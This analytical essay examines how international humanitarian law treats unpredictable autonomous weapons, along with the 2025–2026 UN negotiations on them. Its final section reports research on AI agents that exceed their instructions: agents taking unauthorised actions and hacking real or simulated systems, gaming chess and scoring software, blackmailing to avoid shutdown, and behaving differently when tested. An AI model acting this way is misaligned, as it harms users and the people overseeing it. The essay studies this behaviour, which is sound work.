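The ICRC makes a similar point about guided bombs, which are not autonomous under its definition. A commander who knows that a bomb steers by GPS knows that false GPS signals can send it off course, and one who knows that it follows a laser knows that smoke can block the beam. Explaining how a weapon works thus helps the commander predict what it will do in conditions that nobody has tested. Such an explanation is valuable evidence, but it is not a separate legal requirement. Explanations also matter after an attack because, as the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* points out, opaque software makes it harder to investigate what went wrong.

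IHL requires a commander to be able to direct and limit a weapon, but it does not treat soldiers as weapons. Soldiers have legal duties of their own, can refuse an unlawful order and can face trial. The law may therefore accept uncertainty about soldiers that it would not accept about a machine, even one with a better record. A captain who sends a platoon into a village, for example, cannot foresee every shot, and a frightened soldier may give a poor account of why he fired. The ICRC insists that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine, so the machine's user must do some of the thinking beforehand that a soldier could do on the spot. Comparing machines with soldiers is more useful when a commander has a choice of weapons, because the duty of precaution may favour whichever option is likely to harm fewer civilians.

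### Weapons that change after activation

If a weapon's software changes in flight, the commander is relying on tests of an earlier version. This is the strongest part of the ICRC's argument, and even Trumbull accepts that learning after activation adds further uncertainty, because a weapon may modify its behaviour without human input.

The ICRC sometimes applies the argument too broadly. Its final recommendations give weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as an example of those likely to be unpredictable. But engineers can train a neural network, stop the learning and install the fixed version in a missile. That version may be opaque, but it doesn't change between tests, so testers can measure its error rate. Its errors may still be too common, or the tests too unrepresentative, but those are faults of a particular weapon or its testing, not of machine learning as such.

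It also matters what the software can change. Learning to fly more steadily in strong wind does not change which objects a drone will attack, but revising how it recognizes tanks does. A mistake early in the flight could then affect every later decision. If the drone classifies a tractor as a tank and learns from that example, it becomes more likely to attack the next tractor.

The ICRC's reasoning about swarms is weaker. It observes that people can know a complex swarm's performance only as probabilities that depend on the expected surroundings, and finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. But artillery officers also rely on probabilities, such as a missile's circular error probable.

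The ICRC could reply that the two sets of probabilities differ greatly. Gunners have fired the same kind of shell thousands of times, and most misses land fairly close to the aim point. A swarm that misidentifies an object may strike it anywhere in the search area. Its units may also react to one another, so that one false detection draws in the rest. These differences are a strong argument against using a swarm that nobody has tested thoroughly in realistic conditions. They do not show that every complex swarm is indiscriminate by nature, since some may behave quite predictably.

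### Limits on area, time and targets

A commander may be able to use an unpredictable weapon safely by restricting where it operates. The simplest restriction, which Schmitt suggested, is to use the weapon only where there are no civilians. This argument predates the current debate about machine learning. In 2012 the Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity* argued that fully autonomous weapons could not meet legal standards. Schmitt's reply and *Out of the Loop*, by Schmitt and Thurnher, both argued that autonomy does not in itself make a weapon unlawful.

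Trumbull applies the same reasoning to his drone. Its operator could use it at night, when school buses are unlikely to be carrying children. The operator could also locate schools, where buses usually park overnight, and program the drone to stay at least 500 feet (about 150 metres) away from them. A smaller warhead would reduce the danger to people near a real armoured vehicle. The software would still mistake one bus in ten for a target, but it would come across far fewer buses, and most of them would be empty.

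These precautions work because testing has revealed what the drone gets wrong. A commander who knows that it confuses buses with armoured vehicles can keep it away from schools. If the drone learns during flight and starts attacking ambulances, the same precautions don't help, because nobody could have known to keep it away from hospitals. The only limits that help against an unknown error are those that work for any error, such as a small area without civilians, a short operating time or a single warhead.

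Engineers can make such limits independent of the learning software. A separate timer could disable the warhead after 20 minutes, and a separate navigation unit could disable it if the drone left a defined area. The Hague one-hour rule for drifting mines likewise limits the danger without requiring anyone to predict which ship a mine will meet. The navigation unit would need protection against false GPS signals, or an enemy could lead the drone into a town while its instruments showed that it was over a desert.

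With independent limits of this kind, the fourth step of the argument fails for at least some unpredictable weapons. If every object a drone could strike within its area is a lawful target, its user has limited its effects, even if the user cannot explain any of the drone's decisions. Whether the drone passes the aiming test is less clear, because its user has aimed it at an area rather than an object. Aiming at an area is easier to defend for a stretch of sea where the only ships belong to an enemy fleet than for a desert that is empty except for one tank.

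The ICRC would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons even for use at sea, although it recommends area and time limits for those that are sufficiently predictable. This may be because states will not confine a useful weapon to places without civilians, or because limits can fail. Both are good arguments for a new treaty, and the ICRC acknowledges that states have often banned weapons that existing law did not absolutely prohibit. The argument that Article 51(4) already bans unpredictable autonomous weapons is convincing only for those whose choice of targets can change after activation and whose users have no independent means of containing them.

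Even under the narrower reading, the ban on indiscriminate attacks still protects civilians. The ICRC also argues that using an autonomous weapon is an indiscriminate *attack* if the user cannot sufficiently understand and predict its effects in the particular circumstances. Its example is a weapon meant for military troop carriers, used in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Such an attack is unlawful even if the same weapon would be acceptable at sea. Whether the weapon is also indiscriminate by nature matters mainly to the state deciding whether to acquire it.

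### Reviewing a weapon that keeps learning

A weapons review can establish a good deal about a weapon whose software does not change. Reviewers can compare the test conditions with those in which the army expects to use the weapon, check how often it failed and attach conditions to its use. Buchan imagines an armed vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. Reviewers could approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it.

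If the vehicle keeps learning, the checklist may go out of date. The ICRC requires a new review whenever learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. Lawyers cannot do this while the weapon is in flight, so on this view they could never properly approve a weapon that changes its target selection during an attack.

Between missions, the army could stop the learning and test the new version. To show again that its error rate is below 1%, the testers would need 299 more tests without failure, unless they had good reason to think the earlier results still applied. With weekly software updates, this would require more than 15,000 tests a year for one type of setting. Simulations would make testing cheaper, but they may leave out whatever confuses the weapon in the field.

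Under Buchan's rule, only a material change to a weapon requires a new review. This suits ordinary upgrades, when engineers know what they have altered. It works less well for a weapon that alters itself, because someone has to keep checking the weapon to find out whether a change is material. Such checking is close to the continuous review that Buchan considers unnecessary and that Australia plans to carry out throughout an autonomous weapon's life, including while it is in service.

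Reviewers can also assess the limits on a weapon instead of trying to predict everything it might learn, since they cannot certify an error rate for software that does not exist yet. They can test whether the timer works, whether the learning software can override it and whether the weapon shuts down when it leaves its area. They can then approve the weapon only for places where even the worst strike it could make within those limits would be lawful.

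Buchan would require technical experts to satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, he suggests limiting it to defensive uses or stable surroundings, or keeping it under direct human control at all times. If those measures are impossible or inadequate, he suggests rejecting it. Constant human control would remove much of the reason for buying an autonomous weapon, so an army would have a strong incentive to keep the target-selection software fixed.

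### A strike on air defences in a city

In 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, published a set of imaginary military operations for states to use in discussing these questions. The set has 43 operations, with legal questions but no answers, according to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026). *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) places many of them in a war between two fictional states, Alpha and Beta. One is a strike on air defences in the urban area around Beta Prime, a major city in Beta's administrative and industrial heartland.

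The compendium leaves users to choose the weapon. Suppose Alpha sends a drone that searches for air-defence radar signals and dives into their source. These radars are among the easiest targets to justify because they are military objects by nature, unlike a requisitioned truck, which can soon become civilian again. But the city also contains civilian transmitters, such as weather radars and telephone masts, some on the roofs of occupied buildings.

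Suppose first that the drones have fixed software and a 1% chance of mistaking each civilian transmitter they examine for a military radar. If Alpha lets a group of them search the whole city and they examine 200 civilian transmitters, the chance of at least one mistake is about 87%. If Alpha knows roughly where the battery is and limits the search to a small area with five civilian transmitters, the chance is about 5%. The wider search would be very hard to defend, but a commander could reasonably consider the smaller one, taking into account who lives near those five transmitters and how many lives the radar threatens.

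Now suppose Beta changes its radar signals every few minutes, so Alpha's engineers let the drone learn new signals during the flight. The new version may be much better at finding the battery, but the 1% figure no longer applies to it. The commander has to assume the drone could strike any of the five civilian transmitters, including one on a hospital roof. A smaller search area might exclude the hospital, if Alpha knows where the battery is.

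Persi Paoli and colleagues encourage users to vary the conditions, for example by making the intelligence less reliable or disrupting communications. Either change would make the learning drone harder to justify, because with poor intelligence Alpha would need a larger search area, and without communications nobody could call the drone back. Another question in the compendium is whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same purpose. If Alpha can locate the battery precisely enough to draw a safe search area around it, it may be able to hit the battery with an ordinary guided missile, and the duty of precaution may then require it to do so. The learning drone is most useful when Alpha doesn't know where the battery is, but in a city that is also when using it is most likely to be indiscriminate.

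## What governments have agreed about autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. But in September 2026, after twelve years of discussion under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, governments agreed by consensus on draft rules for them. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) wrote the rules, and its drafts contain a version of the effects test.

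In 2023, the convention's parties instructed the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This meant the Group had to write the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a "rolling text" and revised it between sessions. The Group works by consensus, so any government could block a sentence it disliked.

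### The effects test in the December 2025 draft

The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025), from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), is divided into five boxes. Box III contains the prohibitions.

Paragraph 1 of that box prohibits all use of autonomous weapons that are "inherently indiscriminate" or "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL". The word "otherwise" implies that an inherently indiscriminate weapon has no lawful use. That is close to the any-use test, so paragraph 1 would probably not prohibit a weapon that an army could lawfully use in an empty desert.

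Paragraph 2 prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The wording adapts Article 51(4)(c). Paragraph 2 refers to IHL instead of the Protocol, so it also makes sense for states outside the Protocol. It omits the closing condition about striking without distinction, which avoids the dispute over "consequently". It also ties the test to "the circumstances of their use", so a weapon's lawful use in the desert does not excuse using it to attack a city.

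The most important change is the word "anticipated", which seems to bring back a concern with unforeseen effects that was in the ICRC's 1956 draft but not in the Protocol. Under a literal reading, a weapon breaks the rule if its user can limit its effects but not anticipate them. A government defending such a weapon could answer that "as required by IHL" applies to both verbs, and that IHL requires only a reasonable estimate. That is probably the better reading, but a commander who can make no estimate at all would still break the rule, and nobody would have to prove that the expected harm was excessive.

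In the rest of Box III, paragraph 6 calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and paragraph 7 lists measures that states "should" take to ensure it. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a mechanism that destroys or disables it, much as the Hague convention of 1907 required for drifting mines. They should keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. An inspector could check most of these measures without knowing how the software makes decisions.

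### Who may change the mission

Under paragraph 7C, states should ensure that an autonomous weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

The draft does not define mission parameters. The best guide is its preceding paragraph, which lists limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. Suppose officers send a drone to hunt air-defence radars in one district of a city for 20 minutes. If the drone extends its search to the next district, or begins attacking telephone masts, it has changed its mission. The answer is less clear if the drone learns a new radar signal during the flight. It has rewritten a parameter if the parameter is the stored list of signals, but if the parameter is "air-defence radars", it has only become better at finding them. An army would naturally prefer the broader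 description, but the drone could then add a hospital's transmitter to its list by mistake without formally changing its mission.

The word "significantly" is a second problem. It is presumably meant to let a drone adjust its route or speed, but the draft does not explain who decides what is significant, and a small change in recognition software can greatly change what the drone hits. Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the word caused concern at an online consultation with observers in January 2026. The next full draft was apparently stricter. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement that Bonnie Docherty read to the Group on 1 September, describes the clause as an assurance that "only a human can change" the target and mission parameters.

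The mission-parameter clause does not depend on harm. A drone that gives itself a new target type breaches it even if everything the drone then destroys is a lawful target. In this respect the clause resembles the 1956 draft more than limb (c), because the draft dealt with weapons escaping their users' control. The clause would be the obvious model for a rule on AI agents that give themselves new aims.

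### What changed between July and September

The Group received two drafts of its final report, on 7 July and 3 September 2026, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The July draft replaced the boxes with numbered paragraphs, so the effects test became paragraph 32 and the measures on human judgement and control became paragraph 36. Paragraph 39(c) added a requirement, absent from the December text, that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

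The ICRC wanted to keep all of this. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats paragraphs 32 and 39(c) together as putting the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. That matches the ICRC's legal argument that a weapon nobody can understand or predict is already unlawful. The ICRC also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and wanted to restore a limit, dropped after December, that would have restricted other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC argues that these objects are likely to remain lawful targets until the weapon reaches them, unlike a bus that carries soldiers for a morning.

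On the last day of the session, Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) that the two countries' objections might prevent any agreement. They spent nearly 15 hours that day revising the document, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), an Indian news agency's summary of a Washington Post investigation. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had to leave. The US and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had sent. That evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", and the session's report is dated 4 September although the meeting finished in the early hours of the 5th.

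Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what disappeared. The table compares the three versions on the most relevant points.

| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Prohibits use | Prohibits use | Ban appears to remain, in paragraph 32 |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |
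| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Only a human may make changes | Clause still in paragraph 36 hours before adoption |
| Ethical considerations | Users should have due regard for them | A human should assess them | Not mentioned |
| Law that the rules refer to | International law, IHL in particular | International law, IHL in particular | IHL only |

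The adopted report also omits earlier references to the design and development of autonomous weapons. This matters for the effects test because engineers have to build in a timer or a perimeter before anyone uses the weapon. Paragraph 37 still covers legal reviews, so states that carry them out can examine the design, but the report puts less emphasis on the stage when a fault is easiest to fix.

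### "Anticipated" and "predictable"

"Anticipated" refers to the effects a user expects an attack to have, while "predictable" describes the weapon.

Suppose a navy releases 20 drones over a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships, and a separate timer disables them after half an hour. The drones' software is so complicated that nobody can predict which ships they will attack. The navy can still anticipate the effects well enough, since the drones can hit at most 20 warships and nothing else. Now suppose an army has a thoroughly tested drone that attacks every truck of a certain model, and releases it in a region where an unknown number of farmers drive that model. The drone does exactly what its designers expect, but the army cannot anticipate who will die.

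The first weapon could pass paragraph 32 and fail the July version of paragraph 39(c), while the second could do the reverse. The Group kept "anticipated", the word closer to existing law, under which an attack is judged by what the commander could foresee. But by dropping "predictable", it gave up a requirement that engineers could have tested before the army bought the weapon.

The deletion could also weaken the ICRC's legal argument, because a government that wants to buy an unpredictable weapon can now say that states considered a requirement of predictability and removed it. But a deletion that two states insisted on is poor evidence of what all the others think the law requires. Human Rights Watch reports that the provisions Russia and the United States weakened had wide support. Negotiators may also delete words because they believe other words already cover the point.

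Losing the word "explainable" probably changes the law less, since IHL contains no separate duty to explain how a weapon works. Losing traceability matters more in practice, because if nobody can reconstruct why a drone struck a particular house, investigators will find it hard to determine whether the commander was reckless or unlucky.

### "Control" and "judgement"

The Stockholm research institute SIPRI names "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as one of the two themes that received particular attention in the Group's 2025 sessions. Control and judgement do not always go together. A captain who studies the intelligence, approves a strike and launches a drone that nobody can recall has exercised judgement but has little control left. An operator who watches 40 drones, ready to stop them, has some control but may never form a judgement about any single target.

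American policy uses the word "judgement". The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September. Human Rights Watch wanted the Group to put "human" before both "judgement" and "control". Its concern is understandable, because a text that requires "human judgement" but only "control" might allow another computer to do the controlling.

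According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report affirms that compliance with international law requires both judgement and control. Control matters more than judgement for the effects test, because a commander can judge an attack conscientiously and still release something that nobody can stop. Judgement matters more for proportionality, which requires someone to compare civilian lives with a military gain.

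The Group also removed a provision for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The Washington Post had earlier reported that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A chatbot that only suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon if a person still decides whether to fire, but at that rate a single reviewer would have had about 86 seconds for each target.

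### What counts as an autonomous weapon

All of these rules apply only to systems that fit the description in paragraph 25. Such a system combines weapons and technological components "operating together", and must be able to find, choose and strike a target with fatal results without a human operator stepping in. Aurel Sari, whose reading of limb (c) relies on proportionality, examines this description in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

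Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari thinks that phrase limited the description to parts a weapon needs to work. A missile battery needs its launcher, for example, but can fire without data from a weather station. The chair told delegates that the new words mean much the same. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together in a loose network, where a different sensor may find the target and a different launcher may strike it each time.

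Sari's objection is serious for anyone who has to review such a weapon. A network of ten sensors, five analysis programs and four launchers can form 200 chains, each with one sensor, one program and one launcher. If each chain counts as a weapon system, reviewers may have to examine sensors and software that nobody would call weapons, and they cannot know in advance which chain will form in battle. A weapon's effects are also harder to anticipate when its parts keep changing.

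The reference to loss of life reflects an older dispute over the word "lethal". SIPRI records that China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping it, partly because it appears in the Group's title and mandate. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript produced by speech-recognition software, the chair explained on the final day that a system's capabilities matter, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can kill would therefore be covered even when its operators send it against an empty truck. Malware that can only wipe disks, as NotPetya did, would probably fall outside the description.

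The chair also distinguished between a category of targets, such as tanks, and a specific group that officers have picked out, such as one formation. A system that selects among the tanks it finds is still autonomous in the Group's sense, even though a person chose the category.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

By early September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, when Brazil spoke on the group's behalf. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the convention, a majority of its 128 members. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution at the UN. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, had already proposed a mandate to finish a draft protocol by 2028. His plan allowed fifteen negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude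 by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to finish in 2027.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing IHL governs these weapons, according to the legal news service Jurist. It had earlier insisted that the talks balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Britain has been closer to the American position than to that of the seven. In 2023 it joined the United States and five other governments in proposing draft articles based on existing IHL.

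Russia is right that international humanitarian law already applies, and the December draft says so in Box II. The disagreement is over whether its general rules are specific enough to restrain an army that wants the weapon, and the history of cluster munitions suggests they are not.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night. Supporters of a treaty first offered a "framework protocol", then a "protocol", and finally an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and its head of delegation was said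 to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The Group therefore has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. It will then recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Løvold may be too pessimistic about the text, since the Group could use the extra time to restore some of what it cut in September. But the new mandate does not make a binding result more likely, because Russia and the United States can each still block one. States could get around this by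 negotiating outside the convention, as they did over cluster munitions, but the largest military powers would probably not take part.

### What the agreed elements are worth in law

The elements are the conclusions of an expert group, not a treaty, so a government that ignores one breaks the law only if it also breaks a separate legal rule.

Before joining the consensus, Turkey said in a statement on the last evening, recorded in the UN transcript, that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not change existing ones. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It understood the paragraphs containing "must", including paragraph 32, to restate only the duties that each state already has, and it considered legal reviews a matter for each state under its own obligations. Turkey read the mission-parameter clause as allowing autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection,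 within limits that a human has already authorised, and denied that "control" means constant direct human control. It also opposed using the Group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

On this view, paragraph 32 adds nothing for parties to the Protocol, which must already comply with limb (c). For a state outside the Protocol, it has force only if the effects test is customary law, and limb (c) has the weakest support as customary law of the three limbs. The Group's consensus could have strengthened that support considerably. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol but took part in the talks, and a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit would be useful evidence of what such states accept as law.

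Turkey also said that by accepting the text it was not acknowledging that these formulations reflect settled customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. That disclaimer applies only to Turkey, and a court could still give weight to the fact that no government blocked the text. But a lawyer who cites the report as proof of customary law will have to explain why at least one state that joined the consensus attached this disclaimer.

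## Evidence that AI agents go beyond their assigned task

Negotiators in Geneva drafted a clause to stop autonomous weapons from changing their own missions. AI agents already exceed their instructions in civilian work, and developers, government testers and academics have measured how often. Anyone applying Article 51(4) to such an agent would need to know how often it exceeds its instructions, what it does when that happens, and whether there is a worst case that a commander could estimate beforehand.

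### Four kinds of excess

Suppose an army gives an AI agent control of several drones and orders it to destroy the air-defence radars in one district of a city. The agent could depart from that order in four ways, which people often run together:

- It makes an *error* if it tries to carry out the order and fails, for example because it mistakes a telephone mast for a radar.
- It *exploits a badly specified goal* if it satisfies the wording of the order, or the army's way of scoring it, without achieving what the army wanted. If the army counts radars that fall silent, the agent might switch off its own receiver.
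- It *takes unauthorised steps towards the assigned goal* if it still hunts the radars but breaks into a civilian telephone network to find them.
- It *pursues a different goal* if it attacks something unrelated to the radars, or acts to stop the army from replacing it.

A more capable agent should make fewer errors, but it may be just as likely to try to break into the telephone network, and more likely to succeed.

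Tests record what an agent did but not why, so they cannot always separate these cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models about their conduct after testing them. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often described prohibited actions as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Such actions could count as errors or as unauthorised steps. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) bases its classification on observable effects instead, such as using resources outside the task, publishing something after a stop signal or taking an irreversible step before getting the required approval. An investigator could establish any of these from records without working out the agent's goal.

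### How often agents exceed their instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of agents overstepping. The researchers collected 44 real cases and built 286 tasks from them, including office work, coding and shopping. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total.

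The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. Rates for particular combinations of model, effort and framework ranged from 10.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, for the Chinese model GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. The agents overstepped only slightly less often when doing so would cause direct harm (17.9% of cases) than when it would not (20.8%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often (14.0% against 21.6%), but Zhang and colleagues did not assign which agents would consult, so the difference may partly reflect which agents and tasks led to a question.

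In many of these cases, the agent could have completed its task without exceeding its limits. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 test cases, each with a permitted route to success and a tempting forbidden shortcut. In 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without breaking the limits.

Differences between models are much larger in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring software, which exploits a badly specified goal, and crossing a boundary by taking an unauthorised step. One agent, assigned to free up space in storage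 that several teams shared, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

The margins of error are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Margins of that size still can't explain the difference between the top and bottom of the list, so it makes little sense to ask how often AI agents in general exceed their task.

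The more tasks an agent does, the more likely it is to exceed its limits at least once, just as an autonomous weapon is more likely to make a targeting error the more it is used. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% of tasks, the chance is about 55% over 100 independent tasks. At the 19.2% average that Zhang and colleagues found, it is 88% after ten tasks.

Most incidents in which agents go beyond their task probably do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints from users about misbehaving agents. Software rated the harm as negligible in 41% of the incidents and as severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an agent that did its job, so the collection cannot show how common incidents of any severity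 are.

### Badly specified goals and the drone that never flew

The research group Palisade told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) summarises the results. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. The instruction to win did not mention the rules of chess because the people who wrote it took them for granted. The models could only cheat or lose, so the experiment shows what they may do when they cannot win fairly, but not how often they would cheat in a game they could win.

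The best-known military story about a badly specified goal is fictional. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his account, a simulated AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator could veto each strike. Vetoes deprived the drone of points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

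After newspapers picked up the story, Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. The Air Force had never run such a simulation, and he had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He still considered the outcome plausible. The story is evidence only of what one officer thought could happen, and the imaginary drone pursued points as its trainers had defined them, without adopting a new goal. Writers still cite the story as a test result and tend to present it as a machine turning against its masters.

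### Unauthorised steps towards the assigned goal

AISI's cybersecurity tests give models a hacking problem and specify which systems they may attack. Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried to go outside those limits at least some of the time. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it did this, and says this suggests that training matters more than raw ability.

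The institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains, another language model simulated the whole environment, so nothing the agent did could reach a real computer. The testers switched off the filters that normally block malicious hacking and asked the agent only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the agent wrote malicious code and got it into a simulated software project outside the task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, in a smaller set of tests. NotPetya's makers had used a similar attack, through an accounting program, to reach their victims.

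When testers told the agent plainly that anything they had not listed was out of bounds, full attacks in the ten scenarios most likely to produce one fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 (8%). Much of the original excess therefore came from loose instructions, which a careful military order could avoid, but the remaining attacks are harder to explain that way.

The agent also often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automatic reply instructing it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as consent, even after noting that no human had written the message. A lawyer defending the agent's users could argue that they had in effect delegated the decision, and they had at least left no one in place who could refuse permission.

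Agents have also attacked real targets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that they were looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models also attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI tests. These cases show that agents can overstep outside artificial environments, although the agents were taking hacking tests at the time.

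### Pursuing a different goal

Evidence that agents adopt goals of their own is thinner. The most cited example is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which gave 16 models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Some models used blackmail even when the replacement system would have pursued the same goal, so their assigned goal gave them no reason to prevent the replacement.

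Anthropic had deliberately removed most of the models' other options and said it knew of no such case in ordinary use. The models are well over a year old, and their successors may behave differently. The study is better evidence that a different goal can emerge under pressure than of how often this happens.

AI models may also notice that they are being tested. AISI warned that GPT-6 Astra might have acted differently because it recognized the simulation, which could mean that the test overstated the danger. Anthropic found the opposite pattern in Claude Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. Tests could therefore overstate or understate the danger, and nobody can correct a score for this bias without knowing its direction.

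### Whether the excess has a ceiling

A commander who knows how often an agent exceeds its task still does not know how bad the worst case could be. An agent that oversteps once in a thousand missions might fly 100 metres too far, or might disable a hospital's computers.

In the cases so far, the limits on harm have come mostly from the agent's surroundings. AISI once gave a model a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. The attempt did no damage, but the institute says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. The security of the test systems limited the harm, much as a separate timer or perimeter limits a drone whose software is unpredictable.

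The agents' abilities also limit how far they can go beyond their task. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue published by an AI evaluator, reports that none of the agents it covers took effective steps to disable monitoring, and that keeping an unauthorised copy running against a determined effort to shut it down appeared well beyond them. This is reassuring about those agents, but each new generation of models is more capable.

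Groups of agents are harder to limit because the agents copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70%, against 32% of those that had not).

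In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. As a rough illustration, if three agents who have not seen cheating before see each new cheat, and 44% of them copy it, each cheat leads to about 1.3 more. As in an epidemic with a reproduction number above 1, cheating then keeps spreading until it runs out of unexposed agents. The real reproduction number depends on how the network connects the agents. Because agents with a cheating neighbour cheat more often, the earlier calculation, which treated each task as independent, can badly understate the chance that many agents go wrong together.

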